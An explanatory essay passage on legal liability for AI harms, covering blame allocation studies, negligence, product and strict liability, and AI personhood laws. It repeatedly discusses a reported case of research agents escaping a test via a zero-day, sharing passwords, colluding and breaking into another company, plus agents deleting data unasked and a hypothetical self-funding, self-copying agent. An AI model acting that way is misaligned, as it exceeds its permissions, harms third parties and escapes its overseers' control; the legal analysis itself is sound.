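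The size of the gap depends on how badly a human must behave to deserve punishment. Danaher requires intent to harm, reckless indifference to harm or gross negligence. By that standard, a merely careless company might owe damages without deserving punishment, while a company whose managers ignored a serious warning might well deserve it, which would leave no gap.

*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) treats the wish to punish as a deontological intuition, roughly a feeling that an act is right whether or not it does any good, and tries to undermine such intuitions. If the argument succeeds, a frustrated wish to punish is not a sign that justice has failed, though it is still a practical problem because angry people may turn on whoever is nearest. Danaher could agree with much of this, since he does not object to autonomous robots or say that anyone urgently needs to fill the gap.

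### The nearest human and the convenient machine

Angry people can blame someone who had little control over what happened. In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish named one form of this the "moral crumple zone", which Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe as placing excessive responsibility on the nearest human operator. A car's crumple zone is built to crush in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

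Suppose a bank employs a clerk to approve an AI system's decisions to block or release payments, and gives him four seconds for each. He approves the release of a payment that empties a customer's account. The customer and the bank can both blame him because his name is on the approval, although nobody could have checked the payment properly in four seconds. The same could happen with weapons. Sparrow accepted that having a human approve every attack would avoid his problem about responsibility for a while, but he expected the speed of battle to make the human a hindrance. If an army kept the human anyway and gave him no time to think, he could be blamed for attacks he did not control.

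Blaming the operator can still be fair. Awad and colleagues found that when a driver and an automated car both made mistakes, people blamed the driver more than the car. They may have been right if the driver had plenty of time to brake and was looking at his phone. Whether the blame is fair depends on what the operator knew, how long he had to act and whether he could have stopped the machine.

The opposite mistake is to make the machine a scapegoat for its maker. An airline whose software overcharges thousands of passengers might announce that "the algorithm" made an error, even though people bought the software, tested it and set its targets. The machine is a convenient scapegoat because it doesn't defend itself in public and the blame does it no harm. Shifting blame this way is harder in California courts, where AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

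Whether scapegoating works on the public is less clear. In Joo's studies, seeing a mind in an AI lowered the company's share of the responsibility only when people had to divide a fixed total. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer who had skipped safety tests more than the AI that hacked the bank, but they knew about the skipped tests because the story mentioned them. A company that wants to blame its software has reason not to disclose such a lapse.

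### Calling an agent "rogue"

Critics of OpenAI say this happened after the Hugging Face attack. In a November 2026 article, Stephanie Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue", "autonomous" or "misaligned". They argue that what a model produces is "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans", and that investigators who begin by asking why the model behaved as it did risk helping the company build its defence. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of safeguards for which a company can be held responsible.

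Their best evidence is how long OpenAI took to stop its models. It confirmed on 20 July that its own models had carried out the attack, but did not shut down the research models until 23 July, and found one still running on 29 July, 64 days after the first warning. The main outside investigation, by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, did not assess how well the company's safeguards worked. An account of only the agents' behaviour would leave out much of this.

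The critics are right that "rogue" is a poor word, because it suggests a servant who has turned against a blameless master. "Misaligned" is better, since engineers use it for a model that doesn't behave as its developers wanted, but it also doesn't identify who left the model running.

Investigators can still describe what the agents did, and the case against OpenAI's managers depends on that description. The alarm of 27 June mattered because about 1,200 agents were using an internal tool as a message board, where they shared passwords and ways of breaking in. The critics' own timeline reports this with the agents as the subject of the sentence. If the agents had only crashed the tool, the decision to carry on would have been much easier to defend.

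Preventing another attack also requires an accurate account of what the agents did. Suppose two companies leave the same flaw in their safeguards. One company's agents find the flaw and report it, while the other's use it to attack a third party. Both companies were careless, but only the second has a model that exploits flaws when it finds them, and fixing this one won't change that. A few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, and engineers can't find out why if they may discuss only human decisions.

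A report can be fair without settling whether the agents had goals of their own. It could say that OpenAI resumed its tests two days after an alarm about a serious break-in to its own systems, and that agents in those tests then broke into another company. That description includes both the managers and the machines without using the word "rogue".

### Jurors who may not blame the machine

In an American civil trial, jurors cannot assign fault to an AI system, because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied whom jurors would blame instead. They recruited 199 Americans with university degrees through Prolific and taught them that a party is legally at fault if it failed to take reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened without that failure, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. Each participant then judged two of four stories in which someone loses $100,000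 and sues both the person who used an AI system and the company that deployed it.

| Story | What happens | Answers giving the AI some fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan makes fake recordings of an influencer crying for help. A stranger plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom without calling her. The police cannot tell whether the AI made that recording. | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition follows an AI's diet and a friend's advice to fast. He ignores the AI's warning to see a doctor, and the fasting puts him in hospital. | 9.5% |
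| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI. The company trains the AI on it, and the AI gives strangers long excerpts. | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks an AI to fix his slow website. It deletes the records of a shop that shares his server, without asking him. | 37.1% |

Participants first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 who passed a reading check on both of their stories, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some fault at least once, mostly in the two stories where its behaviour clearly contributed to the loss. One participant gave the AI 65 percent for deleting the shop's data without checking with anyone. Another gave it 35 percent for the same act, but added that the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

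The researchers then told participants that the AI could not bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the 100 percent again among the other three parties. In the leaked manuscript case, three participants had originally assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Each of them reassigned the AI's 15 percent differently.

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the deployer, which made the shares 10, 55 and 35. The second kept the three human parties in the same proportion to one another. That means dividing each human share by 0.85, since 85 percent of the blame did not belong to the AI. The deployer's 40 becomes about 47, and the shares come to about 12, 47 and 41. The third answered 25, 30 and 45, moving the AI's share and 10 of the deployer's points to the victim and the user.

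These choices affect how much money the victim gets. Under the researchers' baseline rules, a court deducts the victim's share of the fault from the $100,000, and each defendant pays only for his own fault. The last column shows what changes under joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect everything he is owed from either defendant who is at fault.

| New shares (victim, deployer, user) | Both defendants can pay | User has no money | User has no money, joint and several liability |
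|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 55, 35 | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12, 47, 41 | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25, 30, 45 | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The first two answers differ by only $2,000 if everyone can pay, but by $8,000 if the user is penniless. The difference can be much greater under a rule that makes a defendant liable for the whole debt only if he bears at least 51 percent of the fault. With a penniless user, the victim would then get $90,000 under the first answer, because the deployer's share is 55 percent, but still only $47,000 under the second. Under the strictest rule in the study, which bars any victim even slightly at fault, the victim would get nothing in all three cases.

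Participants had blamed the AI in 97 answers that passed the check. In 71 of these (73 percent), the deployer did not absorb the whole of the AI's share, even allowing for small differences. Some of it went to the victim alone in 23 answers, to the user alone in 31 and to both in 17. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues call this "blame leakage". But most of those participants had done little more than keep the other parties in proportion. If that is the baseline, blame leaked in only 26 of 95 answers, or 27 percent. (Two answers had given the AI all the fault, which leaves no proportions to keep.)

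The relevant figure depends on how one sees the AI. If it is the deployer's product, or something like its employee, the deployer should answer for all of the AI's fault, and 73 percent of the answers assign the deployer too little. One participant took this view: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." When a separate wrongdoer cannot pay, American courts usually divide the missing share proportionally among the others. If the AI is more like that wrongdoer, only 27 percent of the answers look wrong. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues give arguments for the first view but do not commit to it.

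The study also had no comparison group for either figure. Every participant who had blamed the AI learned that it could not bear fault, and none answered the question a second time without being told this. Some may therefore have moved blame to the victim because they had thought again about how careless he was. The participants also decided alone, without lawyers or other jurors to argue with, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey quit before the end. The study is good evidence that people do not automatically pass a machine's blame to the company behind it, but weaker evidence of how often real juries would do the same.

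In the last part, participants learned how their percentages of fault would turn into money. About two-thirds learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives a victim nothing if he bears half of the fault or more. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned rules without one. One participant cut the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, which raised his compensation from nothing to $51,000, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10 percent to exactly 51, after assuming that the company had told the user his data would be safe. None of those who crossed a threshold mentioned the money. For some of the rules, though, most answers had started too far from the threshold for a small change to make a difference.

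Nguyen, Xu and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely apply joint and several liability to companies and users who are careless with generative AI, since jurors seem unlikely to invent fault just to make a wealthy company pay. They accept that this could be expensive for small developers, which might have to pay a user's share as well as their own. This liability would protect victims when the AI's blame shifts to a user who cannot pay, but it would not help in the 23 answers where the blame shifted only to the victim, because the court deducts the victim's share from the damages.

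## How the law now assigns harm done by a machine

In early October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults in breach of consumer protection law, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. They sued the company rather than the chatbot because the law treats a machine as a thing, like a ladder. Anyone who wants compensation for what a machine did has to seek it from a legal person behind the machine, meaning anything the law allows to hold rights and duties. Companies, cities and ships already qualify, as Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*.

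Someone injured by a machine can sue a person or company on four main grounds: negligence, product liability, vicarious liability and strict liability for dangerous activities. None of these depends on whether the machine was conscious or deserved blame.

The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of these routes because, as Weil notes, most of the practical obstacles to a lawsuit are absent. OpenAI has admitted that its models did it, has published its decision to weaken their safeguards, and can afford to pay. But according to The Straits Times, Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said on 31 July that his company would not take legal action at that time. Without a lawsuit, lawyers can only predict what a court would decide.

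### Negligence

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove the three things the mock jurors learned to look for: that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused harm, and that the harm was foreseeable. If a warehouse owner ignores a forklift's failing brakes and the forklift rolls into a visitor, all three are easy to prove.

Carelessness is harder to prove with an AI agent. A mechanic can testify how often a careful owner checks the brakes, but nobody has settled how a careful developer trains, tests and contains an advanced model. Weil adds that developers cannot verify whether a model's goals are the ones they intended, and that they hold the relevant evidence. An agent that chooses its own means may also do something its developer never thought of. Failing to foresee the details does not excuse the developer, just as it did not excuse the farmer with the bull, but the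 developer can argue that nobody could have expected that kind of harm at all.

Weil thinks Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI acted unreasonably by relaxing the models' safeguards, but he is not sure that it did. Testing a less restricted model had benefits. OpenAI had also trained its models not to behave like this and had isolated the test from the internet. The models escaped through a "zero-day", a software flaw that nobody had yet had a chance to fix.

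However, Weil wrote in the week OpenAI acknowledged the attack, and he does not discuss the alarms of May, June and early July. Because of those alarms, Hugging Face has a better argument, that OpenAI was careless to resume the tests on 7 July after seeing agents get online. Hugging Face would still have to show that a reasonable developer would have waited. That would be harder than showing that waiting would have prevented the attack, since the attack took place during the resumed tests.

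The next company to face such a claim may find it harder to defend itself. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the news agency AFP, in comments published by The Straits Times, that only OpenAI could point to the lack of any precedent. Once AI agents have broken out of tests, he said, it should not be so hard to prove that a developer could have anticipated such a breakout. On 30 July Anthropic, another AI developer, revealed that three of its models had broken into three websites during testing.

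### Product liability

Under product liability, the victim has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. If a kettle's handle comes off and the water scalds her, the manufacturer may have to pay even if it took great care in making the kettle.

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that American law has not yet settled whether AI is a product, a service, a platform or something else. The European Union has settled the question for its members in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which defines software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity.

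The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, so in October 2026 it did not yet cover any products. The original text covered only products launched after 9 December. Because the old rules cover only products launched before that day, neither set of rules would have covered a product launched on 9 December itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. Member states have until 9 December to pass the national laws that put the directive into effect.

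Suppose Matthias's robot pet learns to gallop and runs into a child. Under the new rules, the child's parents would have to prove that the pet did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. The court must consider how the pet's ability to keep learning affects its safety. If the software is too complex for the parents to prove a defect, but they can show that one is likely, the court must presume that there was one unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the defect lies in software that it still controls, for example because it can send the pet updates. In that case, the manufacturer would have a weak defence if it argued that the pet had changed its own settings.

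The manufacturer has a better defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time made the defect impossible to discover. This could matter a great deal for AI, because researchers cannot yet inspect a model and list everything it might do. A developer might argue that no existing test would have revealed the fault. The victim could reply that everyone knew such models sometimes behave in unintended ways, so the danger was discoverable even if this particular fault was not. The directive does not settle this dispute, and it allows member states to remove the defence for some kinds of product.

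It can also be hard to say what counts as a defect in a machine that performs well overall. Suppose a self-driving car has fewer accidents than human drivers but hits a cyclist whom most drivers would have seen. A court would have to decide whether people are entitled to expect only that the car is safer on average, or also that it avoids the accidents a person would avoid.

None of this would help Hugging Face, because only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not for property they use only for work or data they use even partly for work. If an AI agent only copied someone's private files, that person would have to rely on data protection law instead. OpenAI would also have a defence because it never put its research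 model on the market, unless it had put the model into service in the EU.

The EU had planned a second law that could have helped more victims. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the European Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have allowed courts to presume that a fault had caused an AI system's damage unless the defendant proved otherwise, and to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. But in February 2025, as the technology industry pressed for simpler rules, the Commission announced that it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. A parliamentary committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary that May, and the Commission published the formal withdrawal in October. A European company in Hugging Face's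 position would have to prove fault under national law, without the EU's proposed rules on presumption and disclosure.

### Vicarious liability

Vicarious liability makes even a careful employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job. The victim has to prove that the employee did wrong and was doing the employer's work at the time. Weil says this would have made the Hugging Face case simple if the intruder had been human, because OpenAI would have been liable for an employee who broke into another company's servers to cheat on an internal exercise.

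The rule does not apply when an AI agent does the same thing, because an AI is not an employee and, since it is not a legal person, has no legal duties to break. Weil also considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, which covers people who "intentionally" access a computer without permission. Congress wrote it with human intentions in mind. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, not to enter Hugging Face's servers. The agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and went ahead may seem to have had the required intention, but a court would first have to accept that a machine can have intentions. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, does not think courts are likely to accept that yet.

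This is also why Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says the company or individual would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Lawyers often define recklessness less strictly, as knowingly ignoring a serious risk. Prosecutors might meet that definition if they could show that the people who resumed the tests understood the alarms, but OpenAI says they did not.

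Legislators could extend vicarious liability to AI by giving AI systems legal duties and holding companies liable when the systems breach them. Weil thinks OpenAI would then probably be liable for the break-in, because the models were pursuing a high score, the goal OpenAI had set. But he also describes a serious weakness in this approach, which is that a developer would be liable when its model used bad means to do its job, but probably not when the model pursued a goal of its own that it had picked up in training. Similarly, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who breaks a customer's arm while working the door too roughly, but not for one who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival.

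That would excuse developers for the failures that many people fear most. It would also make every case depend on what the machine was trying to do. A lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the July agents that dropped their own tasks to help the group were acting outside their job, like an employee who leaves his post to settle a private quarrel.

### Dangerous activities and wild animals

Some activities remain dangerous even when people take proper care. Someone who blasts rock with explosives or sprays crops from the air is strictly liable, which means the victim does not have to prove carelessness. She still has to prove that the activity is of this kind and that her harm came from the danger that makes it so. A neighbour whose windows shatter in the blast can claim, but one who trips over a box of unused detonators probably cannot.

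The law treats keeping wild animals the same way. If a tiger escapes and mauls a passer-by, its keeper has to pay, even if experts had called the fence perfect. Under the traditional English and American rule, the owner of a dog or other domestic animal is strictly liable only if he knew it had a dangerous tendency, such as biting strangers. Otherwise the victim has to prove that the owner was careless. Many American states have since made owners pay even for a dog's first bite.

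The rules on harm done by animals are the closest existing model for a machine with animal-like reasoning. A court can compensate the victim of a tiger attack without deciding what the tiger understood or whether it had a choice.

Weil argues that developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, should fall under the wild-animal rule. He says OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless but still failed, and the rule exists for risks that remain after reasonable precautions. He adds that the rule would encourage developers to look for the cheapest ways to reduce risk. Suppose better containment would cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5 percent to 1 percent, reducing the average loss from accidents by $4 million. Under negligence, a developer might skip it and hope no court learned it had been available. Under strict liability, the developer would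 pay for any accident, so buying the containment would save it money on average.

The break-in supports Weil's proposal less clearly than he suggests, because the rule for domestic animals might be enough to make OpenAI pay. A dog owner with as much warning as OpenAI had in May and June could not say that he had no idea his dog might bite. The company's defence that staff had not put the signs together might not help much, since courts generally treat what employees learn at work as known to their employer. This is how a developer would fare under each rule:

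| Developer's position | Negligence | Domestic-animal rule | Wild-animal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took care, had no warning | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| Took care, knew of the tendency | Not liable | Liable | Liable |
| Careless | Liable | Liable | Liable |

The wild-animal rule therefore matters most when a careful developer's model does something harmful for the first time. Developers keep releasing models with new abilities, so this may happen often. Under the domestic rule, a developer could also argue that it knew the faults of an earlier model but not those of its successor.

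Tokson says some people would rather ask whether the developer was negligent or the harm was an unavoidable, unforeseeable accident. Strict liability implies only that the company should bear the cost of such an accident, not that it did wrong. That can seem unfair, but someone has to bear the cost, and OpenAI ran the test for its own purposes, without giving Hugging Face a say.

Another objection is that the existing category may not fit. American courts usually reserve it for uncommon activities with a serious risk of physical harm. Developing frontier models is uncommon because very few companies do it, even though millions of people use the models. But Hugging Face's losses were exposed data and clean-up costs, not physical damage. Courts or legislators would have to extend the category to cover such losses.

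They would also need a way to tell which models are "wild". The law classes animals by species, so a tiger counts as wild even if it is tame. "Frontier" is a less stable label, because the most capable model of 2026 may be ordinary by 2028. A rule based on a specific ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, would be easier to apply.

Strict liability might also discourage useful tests. OpenAI was trying to find out how dangerous its models were, and a developer that must pay for every escape might test less. Testing less would cost the developer more in the end if it also had to pay for what an untested model did after release. But victims may find it harder to trace harm to the developer once thousands of customers are using the model, so testing less might still save it money.

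Weil himself raises the problem that some harms would cost more than any developer could pay. Suppose an AI attack on power grids would do $500 billion of damage, and the developer could pay only $50 billion before going bankrupt. A $1 billion precaution that cut the chance of the attack from 1 percent to 0.5 percent would save the world $2.5 billion on average, but it would save the developer only $250 million, so the threat of liability would give the developer no financial reason to take it.

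Weil proposes compulsory insurance, starting when a company begins to use a model internally, or even earlier. For risks too large to insure, he would let courts add punitive damages in smaller cases, scaled to the catastrophe that might have happened. Developers would then pay for near misses, since nobody could collect enough from them after a real disaster. However, courts normally award punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. Awarding them against careful developers would punish companies that had done nothing wrong, which is harder to defend than making them pay for the damage.

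Bills introduced in Rhode Island and New York take a slightly different approach, covering cases where an AI system does something for which a person would have to pay damages. The developer would be liable, however careful it had been, if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model had intended this or been careless. This avoids having to decide which models to treat like wild animals. But a court would have to judge a machine's behaviour by rules written for people, some of which depend on intent.

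### Blaming the software in court

Companies have occasionally tried to escape liability by treating their software as a distinct party. The best-known attempt, described on Mondaq, a website that publishes articles by law firms, was by Air Canada. Its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". In February 2024 a civil tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for what the chatbot said. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. It also does not settle how the law would treat an agent that acts on its own, because this chatbot only answered questions.

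Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers everyone from the company that built a model to the shop that uses it to answer customers.

The defendant may still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that another person or company was at fault. A shop could therefore blame the developer of its chatbot, but not the chatbot itself. According to Mondaq, the law does not create strict liability, so a victim still has to prove her case on one of the usual legal grounds.

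The ban may change less than it seems. If Hugging Face sued in California, OpenAI could not defend itself by repeating that "no human directed" the attack. But it could argue that it had no way to foresee what its models would do, largely because they acted autonomously. Whether that argument succeeded would depend on the alarms, as it would have before the law.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

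Four states had enacted laws against treating AI as a legal person by September 2026, according to AI Frontiers.

| State | Year | What the law provides |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" |
| North Dakota | 2023 | "Person" in state law does not include AI |
| Utah | 2024 | No government body may grant or recognise legal personhood in AI |
| Tennessee | 2026 | "Person" in state law does not include AI, algorithms, software or machines |

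The four laws differ in strength, though AI Frontiers calls them all bans. Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislators removed a prohibition from their bill and left only a general definition for interpreting other laws. Tennessee's law also relies on a definition, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). The early laws, in Idaho and Utah, were not mainly about AI. Liebman traces them to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, and the Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) lists AI alongside plants, weather and astronomical objects.

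Many other states have considered bills but not passed them. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved one by 94 to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. In September a Kentucky legislator proposed that nobody be allowed to treat AI as a person or use it to avoid criminal liability. Bills in Ohio, Missouri and Wisconsin would also declare that AI is not sentient. Under Ohio's House Bill 469, quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), no AI system would count as having "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings".

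When asked how he knew that AI would never have an inner life, the Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, answered that human beings bear God's image and that moral agency comes from that. This is close to the soul argument, and passing a law would not make it stronger. Claggett also doesn't need it to make humans liable for what AI does, because liability doesn't depend on sentience. Owners pay for bites by their dogs, which are sentient, and companies pay for the harm they do even though they feel nothing. The Regulatory Review objects that none of the laws and bills it examined would expire or require legislators to look at the science again, and suggests a ten-year limit.

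Denying that AI is a person does not automatically make anyone else liable for the harm it causes. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, and that companies would therefore be unable to shift responsibility for accidents onto it (*Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, Public Radio Tulsa, 2026, reprinted from Oklahoma Voice). But a hammer's owner is not liable for every injury it causes. A self-driving car company could accept that its software is not a person and still win a negligence case by showing that it took reasonable care.

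A Missouri bill would make the owner or user responsible for any harm an AI causes and would require developers to build in safety mechanisms, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). The state's Chamber of Commerce objects that the bill's definitions are unclear and could lead to lawsuits against businesses that develop AI.

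A ban on legal personhood for AI could protect some companies from liability. To hold developers vicariously liable for harm their AI systems do, a state would have to let those systems bear legal duties, at least for that purpose. Utah has such a ban, so a court there would have to explain why doing this did not amount to recognising an AI system as a legal person.

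## Whether a machine that reasons like a person should be a legal person or be punished

Idaho's legislature has declared that AI is not a legal person, but that does not settle whether making a machine a legal person would ever be useful, or whether a machine could be guilty of a crime. The law has often separated these two questions, though people tend to confuse them because an ordinary adult is both a legal person and capable of guilt. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) mentions an Indian case of the 1920s in which an appeal court appointed a lawyer to represent a family's idol while relatives argued over its custody. The idol had legal rights, even though nobody thought it could commit a crime such as theft.

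A machine could also be guilty without being a legal person. If it understood that it was robbing a widow and could have stopped, it might deserve blame in Idaho as much as anywhere else. A court could convict it only if the law gave it a duty not to steal, which is a small part of legal personhood. It wouldn't need the other parts, such as the right to own property or to sue.

### An AI as a trustee

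Solum, a law professor, asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who holds property and manages it for another person's benefit. He imagined this happening in three stages. At first, a program invests the money and sends out the payments for many trusts, while a human trustee makes the final decisions. Then programs become better investors than people, and people who set up trusts start requiring the trustee to follow the program's advice. The trustee still signs the papers, collects her fee and passes any dispute to her lawyers. Finally, someone who wants to save the fee, or who worries that human trustees sometimes embezzle, names the program as trustee instead.

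American law already lets companies and governments be trustees, though people run them. Solum therefore first asks whether the program could do the job. He considers a simple trust that may hold only publicly traded investments and has written instructions for what happens when a beneficiary dies. A program could manage such a trust without being conscious.

He considers the objection that some trusts call for judgement that a program may lack. Another objection is that the program could not compensate the beneficiaries or suffer punishment if it failed in its duties. If the program invested carelessly, an insurer could compensate the beneficiaries, leaving them no worse off than with an insured human trustee. But an insurer can't be punished on the program's behalf, so insurance doesn't answer the part of the objection about punishment.

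The legal scholar John Chipman Gray, whose 1909 book is the classic discussion of legal persons, doubted the point of giving a legal duty to a thing that can neither understand the law nor act on it. Solum points out that such a duty can work through somebody else. If the law made a tree liable for the damage its falling branches do, somebody would have a reason to have it trimmed. Making the tree's owner liable has the same effect, though, so the example shows that the law could make a thing a legal person but gives little reason to do so.

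In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", who would have to make good the damage they caused. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields objected in an open letter. They said the proposal overrated what robots could do, and that no existing kind of legal personality suited a robot, because a robot could not have human rights and, unlike a company or trust, would not have people directing it. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself declared that AI systems have no legal personality.

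Critics also feared that manufacturers would use electronic persons to escape liability. That would depend on whether victims could still claim from the manufacturer. Suppose a manufacturer gives a robot £10,000 and the robot does £1 million of damage. If the victim can claim only from the robot, she loses £990,000 that she might have recovered from the manufacturer. If she can claim from both, the robot's personhood makes almost no difference to what she can recover.

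Companies already try unusual defences of this kind. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product liability did not apply because it offered a service. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument. Character.AI relied on its users' rights, but if chatbots had rights of their own, companies could try invoking those too.

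Chopra and White conclude in *Artificial Agents* that making AI systems legal persons so that they can make contracts is neither necessary nor desirable, though some people think it is necessary. A company that lets an AI buy its office supplies can be bound to pay for them without anyone treating the AI as a party to the deal.

### Assigning rights and duties one at a time

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community confers because doing so is useful, and they think the community can grant some of them without the others. On their view, the debate goes wrong by asking what a machine really is. They borrow the idea of a bundle from Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that someone can have the right to use land without the right to sell it. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person without having to decide whether it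 was conscious, and the local Māori, who regard the river as an ancestor, have duties to care for it. An AI agent might likewise be given money and a duty to pay for the damage it does, but not the right to vote.

For the money, they suggest something like the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner could give a slave to trade with. The owner was liable for the slave's business debts only up to the value of the fund. An AI agent might similarly have to hold registered capital or insurance before it could do business. But unless the fund was large, this would have the same drawback as the robot with £10,000, because the limit protected the owner at the expense of anyone who dealt with his slave.

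*Can AI Agents have Rights?* (Su and Teo, 2026) also separates rights for AI from consciousness, and presents them partly as a way to counter the power companies have over AI systems.

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre reject two kinds of personhood for AI: natural personhood, which human beings have because of what they are, and juristic personhood, which companies have because it is convenient. They argue that natural personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can be happy or suffer. They doubt that today's neural networks are conscious, and they think any consciousness these systems did have would be the wrong kind, partly because the systems increasingly work as swarms with no single lasting self.

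In *Do Androids Dream?*, the law professor F. Patrick Hubbard (2011) earlier proposed a different test for this kind of personhood. Under his test, a machine should have a right to personhood if it can think and communicate in complex ways, has a sense of being a self with a plan for its life, and can live in a community with others. He requires self-awareness but does not list the ability to feel pleasure or pain, though a being might need to be conscious to care about its plan. A swarm with no lasting self would probably fail both tests.

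Hoel and Aguirre oppose juristic personhood for AI because of its consequences. They think rights give their holder freedom from control, so giving AI rights means giving up some control over it. They also expect AI systems to use any rights they get to obtain more. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, adds that people humanise AI more easily than they humanise companies, and that AI can argue for its own rights. AI can also be copied, so if AI systems could vote, their copies would soon outnumber human voters.

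Leibo and his colleagues have a good reply to the point about voting: nobody has to include a vote in the bundle. Companies have been legal persons for centuries and still can't vote. Hoel and Aguirre can answer that bundles grow. American companies have acquired many rights that their early charters did not give them, and may now spend money to influence elections. Leibo and his colleagues cannot easily promise that an AI's bundle would stay small, because they believe communities will keep revising what personhood includes. They also warn that developers have commercial reasons to make AI seem vulnerable and dependent, which could lead people to demand protections for it. Such demands could start Hoel and Aguirre's slippery slope.

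A draft law in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company" that could own property, sign contracts and go to court with no directors or employees. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), by the law firm Fasken, says the state legislature could take up the bill when it returns in January 2027. A human or another company would put in the capital, and an AI agent would run the business. Investors would normally not be liable for the company's debts unless they had left it short of capital or used it to commit fraud or deliberately break the law. The state would begin with a trial scheme, in which a committee of officials would decide which companies could take part. The law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it.

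Hoel objects that an AI in charge of such a company would in effect inherit all the rights that companies have built up. This objection is stronger against the Delaware bill than against the proposal by Leibo and his colleagues, because the bill starts from the rights of an ordinary company, whereas they would have legislators choose each right for a reason. Someone could agree with them about bundles and still oppose the bill, or ask Delaware to exclude political spending.

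### Agents that belong to nobody

The best practical case for making an AI a legal person concerns agents with no identifiable owner. Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI over the July attack, but California sued on 16 November. Lopez (2026) points out in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that the state knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who founded the AI Rights Institute, then imagines an agent called Lucy that copies itself to a rented server and pays the bills from a cryptocurrency wallet only it controls. Nobody has documented such an agent, though Lopez thinks current technology would allow one.

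Leibo and his colleagues describe a less dramatic case, in which an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers keeps running after its owner dies and harms someone years later. They expect ownerless agents to become common. They considered requiring every AI to have a human or corporate owner, but concluded that this would fail in just these cases, because owners die or hide behind shell companies. Hoel and Aguirre would require registration and human control. Those rules should make most agents easier to trace, but Lucy would not register.

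Leibo and his colleagues take their solution from maritime law. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad and out of reach, so courts can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the victims. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

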